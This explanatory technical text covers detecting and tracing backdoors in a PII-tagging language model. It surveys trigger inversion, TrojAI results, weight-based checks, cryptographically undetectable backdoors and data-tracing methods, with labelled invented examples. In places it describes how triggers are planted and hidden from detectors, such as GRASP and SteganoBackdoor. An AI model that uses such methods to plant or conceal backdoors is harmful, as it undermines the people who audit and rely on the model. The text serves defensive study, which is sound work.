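With images, a search can change each pixel a little at a time in the direction of the gradient. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a model represents each token by an embedding, and no other token's embedding is a tiny distance from that of "cat" in the direction of the gradient.

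One solution is to use the gradient only to rank possible substitutions. If g is the gradient of J with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing the current token there with token w should change J by roughly

estimated gain = (e_w − e_current) · g

where e_w and e_current are the two embeddings. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The auditor then runs the tagger on the most promising candidates and keeps the best.

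This example uses invented numbers and two-dimensional embeddings. The search starts with the two-token string "the the", for which J is −3.0. The embedding of "the" is (0.0, 0.5), and the gradient at the second position is (2.0, −1.0).

| Candidate for second token | Embedding | Estimated gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| hosted | (0.8, −0.5) | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| mirror | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
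| library | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.5 | not tested |
| bicycle | (−0.5, 0.0) | −0.5 | not tested |

For "mirror", the difference between the embeddings is (1.0, 0.0), so the estimate is 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.0 × (−1.0) = 2.0. "Hosted" has the highest estimate but barely changes J when the auditor tries it, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes and swapping one word for another is a large change. The search keeps "the mirror" instead, which raises J to −1.2.

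The search now calculates a new gradient for the first position. "Hosted" would have looked almost harmless in a vocabulary scan, but it might work well here because the tagger has learned to react to "hosted" and "mirror" together. If "hosted mirror" raises J to 0.6, the average PII token scores higher as background than under its correct label.

Suppose the search visits each position in a ten-token string 20 times, and at each visit tests 100 candidates on 50 carriers. It then needs 10 × 20 × 100 × 50 = 1 million runs, a tenth as many as the single-token scan described earlier. The search can get stuck on a mediocre string, so the auditor should repeat it from several starting points.

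The gradient could mislead the search for two reasons. If a trigger works only when all ten of its tokens are present, getting one or two right has no effect, so the gradient can't guide the search toward the rest. Privacy Filter also sends each token through only 4 of 128 sub-networks per layer. The gradient is calculated for the sub-networks currently in use, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a new token that goes through different ones. No one appears to have published a trigger inversion test on a tagger of this design.

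### From T-Miner to DBS

Text methods from around 2021 and 2022 dealt with the problem of discrete tokens in different ways. T-Miner trained a text generator to rewrite inputs until a classifier's output changed, then searched the changes for suspicious words.

Two later methods let each position in the string hold a mixture of all the tokens, so the search can move in small steps. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe both in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. PICCOLO represents each unknown word as a list of probabilities over the vocabulary and adjusts them to cause as many errors as possible. It then checks whether the classifier responds unusually strongly to any of the most likely words, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger.

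The other method, DBS, deals with mixtures that don't correspond to any real token. A blend of "mirror" and "bicycle" might hide names very well even though neither word does, and nobody can put a blend on a web page. DBS controls the mixture with a number called the temperature, τ:

share of token w = exp(z_w ÷ τ) ÷ Σᵥ exp(z_v ÷ τ)

The search adjusts the values z. With three tokens and z values of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 99%. Low temperatures therefore produce a blend close to a single real token, but a search that starts at a low temperature easily gets stuck. DBS changes the temperature during the search so it can explore blends first and settle on single tokens later.

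The PICCOLO paper reports an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The DBS paper tests its method on 1,584 models from three rounds of the TrojAI programme, including the named entity recognition round, and on 120 models with stealthier backdoors. DBS's detection accuracy was up to 43.4% higher than T-Miner's and up to 12.2% higher than that of the search by Wallace and colleagues, which ranks substitutions by gradient.

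### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI is the closest thing to a large public trial of backdoor detection on taggers. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the programme in 2019 and ran it as a series of competitions. The test team built 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image recognition to malware detection and put a backdoor (which the programme calls a trojan) in about half of them.

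The May 2021 round used 960 models for named entity recognition. The team released 192 for competitors to develop their detectors and kept two sets of 384 secret for testing. To make a text backdoor, the team inserted a word or short phrase into training examples and changed their labels. Some phrases were meaningless combinations and others were common idioms.

Each competitor submitted a program that the team ran offline on its own machines. The program received a model, but not the poisoned training data, and had to return the probability that the model contained a backdoor. The table shows the AUC of detectors based on trigger inversion in the text rounds after the early sentiment rounds. The last round mixed named entity recognition with sentiment classification and question answering.

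| Round | Models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition, May 2021 | 960 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 840 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed, January 2022 | 1,050 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

These are good results for detectors that were not given the triggers, and they show that trigger inversion can work on models that label tokens. But the competitors had labelled examples of clean and backdoored models from the same source, which an auditor of a single downloaded tagger would not have.

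The proportion of backdoored models also matters. Suppose a detector recognises 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a competition where half the models have a backdoor, about 89% of its alarms are correct. If only one tagger in 1,000 has a planted trigger, the calculation is

P(planted | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.85) ÷ (0.001 × 0.85 + 0.999 × 0.10) ≈ 0.008

So more than 99% of the alarms would be false. The 85%, 10% and one in 1,000 are invented, but a detector with an AUC of 0.92 could easily perform like this. An alarm is a reason to test the tagger further.

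Later rounds used large language models. In the first of these, in April 2024, two teams achieved a perfect AUC on the 12 secret test models. Reese and colleagues explain that those backdoors were easy to expose because the models had learned exact phrases. Given "mercury", for example, one model would complete its trigger with "laboratory thermometer". In the October 2024 round, a fixed trigger changed the content of the model's answer, for instance by adding an advertisement suited to the question. The detectors' AUC fell below 0.6.

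A tagger is in some ways easier to search than those later models. It has only a few labels, so the auditor can specify the misbehaviour exactly, as a name labelled as background. An advertisement is harder to specify because it can take many forms.

### Searching without examples of backdoored models

Detection doesn't have to depend on a collection of sample models. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, developed a method that needs only the suspect classifier and some clean labelled images. For every pair of classes s and t, it looks for the smallest change v that turns most images of class s into class t:

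minimise size(v), subject to: at least a share π of the class-s images receive label t when v is added

The same change v must work for the whole group of images. Without a planted trigger, this change usually has to be large. If someone planted a trigger that turns s into t, a much smaller change is enough, because the trigger is itself such a change. The method runs the search for every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes, and flags any pair whose v is unusually small.

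Xiang and colleagues designed the method for faint patterns in images, but an auditor can make the same comparison for a tagger. The auditor would measure the length of the shortest string that hides, say, 80% of the spans in a category, instead of the size of an image change. If hiding phone numbers takes two tokens and hiding every other category takes eight, the auditor has reason to examine phone numbers more closely.

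The comparison is less reliable for a tagger because there are only eight categories, and they would differ even without a backdoor. Many surnames are also ordinary words, so names may be easier to push towards background than e-mail addresses. Xiang and colleagues met a similar problem with image classes that a classifier naturally confuses, and extended their test to allow for it. An auditor could instead run the same search on another tagger with a similar design and compare the two taggers category by category, but this only helps if the second tagger doesn't share the trigger.

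### Statistics of the weights

Some methods calculate summaries of the model's weights without running the model. These summaries can include the mean, the extremes and measures of how the numbers in each weight matrix vary together. A program learns from sample models which values are typical of backdoors.

This is much faster than trigger inversion, but results in TrojAI varied. One such detector had an AUC of 0.95 on question-answering models from August 2023, while another had 0.77 on the mixed text round of January 2022. Reese and colleagues report that detection generally becomes harder as models get larger, because a large model can store the backdoor as many tiny changes. They also expect detection to be difficult when a large model has a simple task. Privacy Filter, with 1.5 billion parameters and 33 output classes, may be such a case.

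A simpler test is to check the output layer, which has one row of weights for each class, for a row with an unusually large sum. A trigger that sends inputs of every kind to one class can produce such a row, because that class has to accept a wider range of features. The test assumes that the features reaching the output layer are never negative, which is generally not true of the transformer models used as taggers. Even if it were, the background class already covers all words that aren't PII, such as "the" and "bicycle", so its row could look unusual in a clean tagger.

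Comparing the tagger with its base model removes much of the ordinary variation. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the tagger's and studies what changed:

ΔW = W_tagger − W_base

In TrojAI's question-answering round, subtracting a reference model raised the AUC of one weight-based detector from 0.90 to 0.97. The subtraction made little or no difference in several other rounds, and in one object detection round the detector did no better than guessing with or without it. Reese and colleagues say that models fine-tuned from a common source are easier to check than models trained from scratch, because a detector can examine the changes directly.

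How well this works on a tagger depends on how the trigger got in. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes each of a matrix's 1,000 rows by 1, and an attacker then changes one row by 20. That row accounts for 400 ÷ (400 + 999), or about 29%, of the total squared change, compared with 0.1% for a typical row. An edit like the Lazarus attack could therefore stand out, but the effect of the 400 mislabelled forum passages would probably be mixed with everything else the tagger learned about PII.

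To separate the two, the auditor would want several clean taggers trained from the same base model on similar data. A developer can train these at some expense, but an outsider usually can't and may not have the right base model.

### A benchmark of backdoored language models

A 2026 benchmark tests what auditors can find when they have the weights but not the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe it on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models from base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and others changed the sentiment of its answers.

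They assume the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They argue that finding a backdoor would otherwise be impossible, because a language model has countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it switch languages, much as a trigger would. An auditor of PII taggers can accept this assumption more easily than most, since hiding PII and over-masking are the obvious goals to look for.

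The simplest method in the benchmark, a vocabulary scan, tested a list of suspected triggers and 12,000 random tokens. The planted single-token trigger scored highly in most of the models. But many other tokens also made the backdoored models answer harmful requests, apparently because training the backdoor had made these models easier to manipulate in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle.

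Gradient-ranked substitution did worse at identifying the trigger. The researchers used GCG, a well-known version, and a variant that also rewarded changes in the model's internal signal for refusing. Both found strings that made the models misbehave, but neither recovered a planted trigger in any test.

The best method used second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. The researchers suspected that a planted trigger disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it, whereas an ordinary manipulative string only makes refusal less likely. They scanned a vocabulary and scored each token by how much it caused this disconnection and how much it affected refusal. The combined score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

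GCG-style searches can still be useful for taggers despite these results, because a string that hides most names exposes a fault worth repairing whether or not anyone planted it. The results matter more if the auditor wants to know which training examples caused the fault, because a string that merely has the same effect as the planted trigger may not appear in any of them.

The 42% figure also covers only triggers that a list of candidates could contain. The benchmark includes a backdoor that responds to prompts written in exaggerated youth slang, which no single token would reproduce. Hughes and colleagues consider all their backdoors unrealistically simple and expect a defence that fails on them to fail on better ones too.

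### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft's 2026 method for language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, starts from the fact that models memorise some of their training text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the procedure:

- The scanner has the suspect model generate text, in the hope that some of it repeats poisoned training examples.
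- It looks for pieces of text that recur in the output and treats them as candidate triggers.
- It ranks the candidates by how they change the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others.

The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For a harder set of six models, whose backdoors made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases.

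The first step fails if the model doesn't repeat the poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have activated the backdoor. A trigger that is a style of writing has no fixed words for the model to repeat.

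A tagger like Privacy Filter can't carry out the first step because it generates no text. Training on labels also does less to make the tagger memorise passages, since it must learn which words are PII but never has to reproduce them.

The ranking step could still be useful for candidates from another source, such as the recurring lines in the corpus. An auditor can measure how each one changes the tagger's scores and attention. Reese and colleagues describe research on backdoored BERT models in which the trigger token drew attention to itself regardless of the surrounding text. The forum footer might draw attention from the names near it in the same way, but this would need testing on a tagger.

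If the developer publishes the original language model, the auditor can run the full scanner on it. The scan could reveal a trigger planted during pretraining, but not one that came in with the PII labels, because the original model was not trained on them.

### What a successful search proves

Finding a string that hides PII doesn't show that someone planted it. The work on natural backdoors showed that ordinary classifiers also have short strings that reverse most of their answers. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The test team trained its models to resist adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors) so that detectors would not mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. Most public taggers probably haven't had that training, so a search is likely to find more of these weaknesses in them.

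Even when a model has a planted trigger, the search may find a different one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also activated the backdoors in its language models.

The auditor can also run the same search on comparable taggers. If the best three-token string found for each of five other taggers hides 25% of names, and the best one for the suspect tagger hides 90%, the suspect tagger has an unusual weakness. If the figures are similar, the string is little evidence that someone planted a trigger, though the weakness may still need repair. The auditor can then search the corpus for the string, or for lines that contain most of its tokens, to check whether it comes from real text, such as a website's footer.

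EX-RAY distinguishes planted triggers from natural ones by finding the features that normally separate two classes and checking whether the trigger changes the same ones. If it does, the method treats the trigger as natural. A footer unrelated to names should fail this check whether an attacker or a careless annotator was responsible, so the check can't determine intent in the footer example.

An unsuccessful search proves even less. It covers only strings up to a certain length, and a trigger made of style, layout or text length may have no equivalent string. Attackers can also train the model to resist the search. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a training method that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that gradients no longer lead to it, without weakening the backdoor. An attacker could also train the tagger to ignore every incomplete version of the trigger.

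### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Its two main results make different assumptions about what the auditor can see.

The first result applies to any classifier, but only when auditors can do no more than submit inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. The attacker adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input. If the check succeeds, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which no efficient algorithm can do except with negligible probability.

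The second result applies even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. It covers simple networks whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. That problem is continuous learning with errors for random Fourier feature networks, and finding a sparse pattern in noisy data for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units.

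The first result means that no series of paired tests can certify a tagger as clean if its developer was malicious and skilled enough, however many carriers the auditor uses. But the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights, and a signature check would be unusual in a tagger. If the attacker added the check as a separate component, comparing the tagger with the published design could expose it.

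The second result doesn't cover a tagger like Privacy Filter, in which training adjusts all the layers. No one has proved that such a tagger can't contain an equally well-hidden backdoor, and its small size doesn't protect it, since the networks in the theorem are even simpler. Both results describe what happens as the cryptographic problem grows, so they don't establish how large a particular tagger must be before searching its weights becomes impractical.

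The theorems give no reason to think that ordinary poisoned data produces undetectable backdoors. In both constructions, the attacker controls how the model is built and keeps a secret key. Someone who mislabels 400 forum passages has neither advantage. The resulting trigger is a fixed line of text that anyone can copy. It makes the tagger miss names on every page where it appears, so an auditor who tries that line will see the effect.

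## Tracing a trigger to its source

An auditor who has seen the tagger miss names when the footer is present knows what the trigger is, but not how the tagger came to react to it. The cause could be a swapped file, the base model, the labelled passages or a later round of fine-tuning. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work. People who only downloaded the tagger can compare files and perhaps test the base model, but the later checks require the training data and a record of where each passage came from.

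### Finding the version where the fault appears

The auditor first compares the downloaded file's hash with the one the developer published. If they differ, the auditor runs the paired test on the developer's file too. A trigger that works only in the downloaded copy got in after release, so it did not come from the training data.

If the published file has the trigger as well, the developer can run the same test on each saved checkpoint. Suppose the team in the footer example saved one after every 100,000 passages and trained on the passages in the order in which suppliers delivered them:

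| Passages seen | Trigger effect rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 200,000 | 0.01 |
| 300,000 | 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 0.88 |
| 500,000 | 0.90 |

These invented figures point to the passages between 300,000 and 400,000. But most teams shuffle their data, so each stretch of 100,000 passages would contain about 80 footers, and the rate would probably climb gradually. The checkpoints could still show whether the backdoor came from the main training or a later round of fine-tuning. If the last checkpoint is clean and the released file isn't, someone changed the weights in between.

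The base model needs a different test because it has no output layer for PII. The developer can add one and train only that layer, using a few thousand carefully labelled passages without the footer. If the resulting tagger misses names when the footer is present, the base model already responded to the footer, as it would after an attack like that of Shen and colleagues. If the tagger still finds the names, that is weaker evidence that the base model is clean, because training all the layers might bring out a response to the footer that the new output layer doesn't use.

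### Finding the footer in the training data

If the base model seems clean, the auditor next searches the labelled passages for the footer. The auditor should search the text as the tagger received it, because extraction from HTML can change line breaks and drop invisible characters. Searching for parts of the footer also helps, in case it contains a date that changes from page to page. If the string came from trigger inversion, the auditor looks for lines that share most of its tokens.

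In the example, the search returns 400 passages. Many harmless lines also recur 400 times, so the auditor has to compare the labels. A second annotator marks the PII in all 500,000 passages, and the auditor counts the passages where the original labels omit some of it. Real labels are never complete, so suppose this happens in 1% of passages overall.

If the footer made no difference, about 4 of its 400 passages would have unlabelled PII, with a standard deviation of

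√(400 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1.99

All 400 have it, which is 396 more than expected. That is about 199 standard deviations (396 ÷ 1.99), far too many to be a fluke even if the auditor had compared millions of lines. But the calculation assumes that omissions in different passages are independent, so it rules out 400 unrelated mistakes and leaves open the possibility that a single skipped batch could explain them all.

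The auditor then groups the passages by source and annotator:

| Group | Passages | With unlabelled PII |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror site, with the footer | 400 | 400 |
| Original forum, without the footer | 3,000 | 30 |
| Other work by the same annotator | 2,000 | 20 |

All 400 unlabeled posts come from one mirror of the forum. The original forum has similar posts with normal labels, so the subject matter is an unlikely cause, and the annotator's other work is no worse than average. This evidence traces the fault to the mirror but doesn't show whether it was deliberate. A script may have failed to load the labels for the mirror's files, or the annotator may have skipped them. Someone may also have set up the mirror and paid the annotator to leave its posts unlabeled. If the team kept old versions of the label file, they might show that the labels once existed and whose account removed them.

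### Retraining without the suspect passages

So far the auditor has found a correlation between the footer and missing labels. To test whether these passages caused the trigger, the team retrains the tagger without them and repeats the paired test. Suppose the trigger effect rate falls from 0.90 to 0.02, the same as for a neutral line. That suggests the passages caused the trigger, but the team should also retrain without 400 randomly chosen passages, to check that the trigger doesn't disappear whenever the training data change slightly. If removing the suspect passages lowers the rate only partway, the tagger is probably learning the same behavior from other passages too.

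Training on the suspect passages alone would take less compute but could wrongly clear them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples that fails to create a backdoor by itself can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They observed this in language models and in an image classifier. Their explanation is that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. The footer passages have the same ambiguity, because a tagger trained on only those 400 could learn never to mark anything. It also needs correctly labelled passages without the footer to learn to leave PII unmarked only when the footer is present.

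### Searching for words that go with a label

A string search is no use if the trigger is a writing style, or if the auditor has a page on which the tagger fails but can't tell which feature is responsible. One alternative is to run the label comparison for every word in the training data. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, do this in a defence called DeBITE, which needs the texts and labels but no model. For a word w and a label, it computes

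z(w) = (p_w − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n_w)

Here p₀ is the share of all texts with that label, p_w is the share among texts containing the word, and n_w is the number of those texts. If "label" means "has unlabelled PII" and the whole footer counts as one word, the result is 199, as above.

Unlike a vocabulary scan, this test can find the footer through its ordinary words. Suppose "hosted" appears in the 400 footers and in 20,000 other passages, 200 of which have unlabelled PII. Then 600 of the 20,400 passages containing the word, or 2.9%, have unlabelled PII, and z is about 28.

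DeBITE removes every word with a z above 3 from the training texts. That threshold would be too low here, because a word in 200,000 passages would exceed it with a share of 1.07% instead of 1%, and harmless causes commonly produce differences that small. An auditor would do better to start with the highest scores. A tagger audit also needs the second annotator's labels. Without them, the auditor can only look for words that tend to appear where no PII is marked, and many words from recipes and product descriptions would score highly.

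Gupta and colleagues tested DeBITE on film reviews with 5% of the training data poisoned. All the poisoned reviews had correct labels. The table shows attack success rates with no defence, with DeBITE, and with CUBE, which looks for outliers in the model's internal representations.

| Trigger | No defence | DeBITE | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 31.5% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
| Sentence structure | 49.9% | 33.9% | 49.9% |
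| Many ordinary words | 66.2% | 56.7% | 66.2% |

DeBITE weakened every attack, even those triggered by style or sentence structure, which also favour certain words. But each attack kept most of its effect. These figures measure how well the defence weakened the triggers and don't show what share of the poisoned reviews an auditor would have found.

### Grouping examples by the model's internal response

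CUBE belongs to a family of methods that compare what happens inside the model when it reads each training example. They need the trained model and its training data, but no suspected trigger. Activation clustering is one of the older ones. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an implementation that works as follows:

- It runs every training example through the model and keeps the output of the last hidden layer.
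- It separates the examples by class and compresses each list of numbers to a few dimensions.
- It splits each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
- It checks the clusters' relative size, how far apart they are and how tightly each one holds together.

The last step matters because k-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. A small, compact cluster far from the rest would be suspicious.

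Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, gives each example a score instead:

scoreᵢ = [(rᵢ − r̄) · v]²

The vector rᵢ is the model's representation of example i, r̄ is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the class varies most. If a trigger causes much of the variation, the poisoned examples lie far from r̄ along v and get high scores.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested spectral signatures as a tracing tool. When the trigger was a yellow square on small photographs, 95.3% of the images the method flagged were poisoned (precision), and it flagged 92.4% of all the poisoned images (recall). When the trigger was a pair of real eyeglasses in face photographs, precision fell to 43.2% and recall to 67.4%. For a backdoor in a malware classifier, precision was 2.1% and recall was 15.1%.

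On a tagger, either method could easily pick up variation unrelated to the trigger. If the 500,000 passages average 150 tokens, they contain 75 million tokens, nearly all labelled background, and only a few thousand are names and numbers from the footer passages. Splitting the background class in two might only separate punctuation from words. The auditor could instead analyse only the tokens that the second annotator marked as PII and the original labels left as background. Those tokens come from 5,000 passages, 8% of which have the footer, so a separate cluster would be easier to see. No one seems to have published such a test.

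Once an auditor has confirmed a few poisoned examples, they can help find the others. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare each training image with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned:

poison score = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified image j)

The value gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and a higher τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The similarity comes from a network trained on other images, so the method doesn't use the suspect model. Against three attacks that need no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. The results might differ for text, and the method depends on correct verification. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned examples whose labels were correct, so a quick read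 isn't a reliable way to decide that a passage is clean.

### Estimating each example's influence

Influence methods estimate how much a particular training example contributed to a particular failure. Retraining the tagger 500,000 times, leaving out a different passage each time, would measure this directly but is far too expensive. TracIn, one of the best-known approximations, uses gradients from saved checkpoints:

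influence of z on x ≈ Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ_c(z) · ∇ℓ_c(x)

Here z is a training passage with its label, x is the failing text with the tagger's wrong output, ℓ_c is the loss (the error that training reduces) at checkpoint c, and η_c is the size of the training step. A positive product means a training step on z also makes the wrong output more likely. The auditor needs the training data, the checkpoints and one example of the failure, but doesn't have to know which part of the text is the trigger.

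Results depend heavily on what the auditor measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested a language model whose backdoor worked only when the trigger appeared in certain kinds of prompt. When TracIn measured influence on the score of the model's answer, its ranking of poisoned examples had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.872, where 1 is perfect. When it measured influence on the loss on the response instead, the area fell to 0.481. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking and retraining cut attack success from 80.9% to about 5%, so the ranking had found examples that caused the backdoor.

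Comparing internal representations scored 0.492, about as bad as using the loss. It selected harmless examples that contained the trigger about twice as often as random choice did. In the footer example, the same mistake would mean flagging correctly labelled passages just because they have the same line at the bottom.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, 5% of the fine-tuning examples had a fixed prefix and a response with altered sentiment. Gradient-based methods consistently did poorly, apparently because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. RepT, which uses gradients with respect to the model's internal representations, ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. The two studies used different backdoors and different versions of the methods, so neither establishes which method an auditor should use on a tagger.

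With a tagger, it is easy to choose what to measure. The auditor can subtract the score of a name's correct label from its background score, do this with and without the footer, and estimate how much each training passage influences the difference between the two results. A passage with an ordinary unlabelled name should raise both results by similar amounts, so its effects should largely cancel out. A passage with the footer should mainly raise the result computed with the footer.

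Individual poisoned examples can also be harder to trace when there are many of them. If 400 passages teach the tagger the same thing, removing one changes almost nothing, so each passage may seem unimportant. Shan and colleagues say this is why influence functions, an older method, had less than 69% precision and recall on the yellow-square attack. On a larger image collection, the influence function calculation was still unfinished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

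### Removing groups until only the cause remains

The traceback procedure of Shan and colleagues works with groups of training examples. It starts from one failing input and its wrong output. It requires the model, the complete training data and the ability to train the model further.

The procedure first estimates how each training example affects the output layer's weights. It computes the gradient that would push the model towards "no knowledge" of that example, meaning equal probabilities for all classes. K-means then splits the examples into two clusters based on these gradients.

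Next, it approximates a model that never saw one of the clusters. It fine-tunes the original model to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the usual answers on everything else. The cluster counts as innocent if the wrong output becomes no less likely:

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

F is the original model, F⁻ is the model without the cluster, and ℓ is the loss for the wrong output y on the failing input x. In the yellow-square attack, this loss started at 0.09. Removing an innocent cluster lowered it to 0.02, while removing a poisoned one raised it to 6.91. The procedure discards the innocent cluster, divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't discard any more.

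Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. These included the eyeglasses (99.5% and 97.1%) and the malware backdoor (99.2% and 98.2%), where spectral signatures did badly. Tracing one failure took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on average. Removing the poisoned face photographs that the procedure missed lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for a random set of poisoned photographs of the same size.

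The procedure can also recognise some failures that no particular group of training data caused. If it can't discard either cluster in the first round, it treats the failure as an ordinary mistake or an attack on a normally trained model. Shan and colleagues report no false alarms in their tests of such cases. For a tagger, this could help separate an ordinary missed name from one caused by a faulty batch, though a batch that an annotator skipped would still look like poison.

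Shan and colleagues tested the procedure on images and malware, and their attacks with wrong labels poisoned 10% of the training data. The footer passages make up 0.08%, so they might end up in a cluster with many clean passages. A tagger also labels each token separately, so the procedure would need a new way to combine the gradients for a passage. An attacker could also design a failing input that makes the procedure identify the wrong supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want reliable records of where data came from and a human decision before anyone assigns blame.

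### Poisoned examples that never contain the trigger

The footer appears in every passage that trained the tagger to react to it, but a trigger doesn't have to. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) planted backdoors that respond to a name or phrase, such as "James Bond", using fluent sentences that did not contain the trigger. An optimiser chose the wording so that training on each sentence would still strengthen the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

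In most of the experiments, they added 50 poisoned sentences to the training set. For film reviews, that was 0.07% of the data, close to the footer's share. They then applied five filters adapted from existing defences, including ONION and STRIP, and retrained on what was left. The filters never removed a clean example, which favoured the defender. With "James Bond" as the trigger and RoBERTa-base as the model, the results were:

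| | Trigger visible in the poisoned text | SteganoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without filters | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| Poisoned sentences left after filters | 3 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Attack success after filters | 14.6% | 88.1% |

SteganoBackdoor's success rate after filtering ranged from 56.7% to more than 99% across 20 combinations of trigger, model and dataset. In every task, the model gave one label to a whole text, so it's unclear how well the attack would work on a tagger.

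Xue and colleagues argue that their method also makes the backdoor hard to trace, but they did not test any tracing method. A search for the trigger would clearly fail, since it would return only mentions of James Bond with normal labels. Word-label association would probably fail too, because the sentences don't have to share any unusual word. File hashes and checkpoint tests don't depend on the wording of the training data, so they would still work for an auditor who knows the trigger.

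Checking the labels may work better than the paper suggests. The poisoned sentences start out with plainly wrong labels, such as a negative sentence marked positive, and in the paper's example the final sentence is still negative. A second annotator might therefore catch many of them without knowing the trigger. In PII data, the equivalent would be a fluent passage containing a name that isn't labeled as PII.

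Influence estimates also look promising. To build each poisoned sentence, the optimiser measures how much one training step on it increases the model's confidence in the attacker's label when the trigger is present. TracIn estimates nearly the same quantity. An auditor who knows the trigger could rank the training examples by TracIn score, and the poisoned sentences should rank high because the attacker selected them for that effect. This inference from how the two methods work still needs to be tested. The filters couldn't use this signal because they had no text containing the trigger to compare against.

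Retraining still works if the auditor uses the same base model. Poisoned sentences made for RoBERTa-base succeeded at least 90% of the time on a separately trained RoBERTa-base classifier, but only 5.5% of the time on BERT-base. Xue and colleagues attribute this difference to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Their results don't entirely fit that explanation, because RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large use the same tokenizer, yet the attack succeeded only 5.6% of the time when moved from one to the other. Whatever the cause, an auditor who retrains a smaller or different model to save money could find that the trigger no longer works and wrongly conclude that the data were clean.

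An auditor who can't identify the individual sentences responsible can still search by supplier, halving the list as with the lines of a suspicious page and retraining each time. The finding by Clarke and colleagues is a reason for caution, because removing half the data might also remove clean examples that the poison depends on. The trigger would then disappear even though the supplier of the poison was still included. The auditor should therefore finish by retraining on the full dataset with only the suspected supplier's data removed.

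Tracing by source is also possible when organisations train a model together without sharing their documents, an arrangement called federated learning. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from one misclassified input and identifies the participants whose contributions caused the error. Jia and colleagues report accurate results on five benchmark datasets, including against attackers who adapted to the method. Hospitals that trained a PII tagger this way could use such a method to find which of them supplied the faulty labels, but they would still have to ask that hospital how the fault arose.

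## Measuring the damage and repairing the tagger and the corpus

By the time a team traces a trigger, the faulty tagger may already have cleaned a whole corpus. Retraining the tagger doesn't remove the names and numbers it left in the corpus, so the team has to repair the corpus too. The first step is to estimate how much the tagger missed.

### Counting the missed spans

Suppose the team in the footer example has cleaned 100 million documents, 50,000 of which have the footer, and that every document contains two PII spans. For the documents with the footer:

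missed with the trigger = 50,000 × 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 90,000

missed at normal recall = 50,000 × 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 2,000

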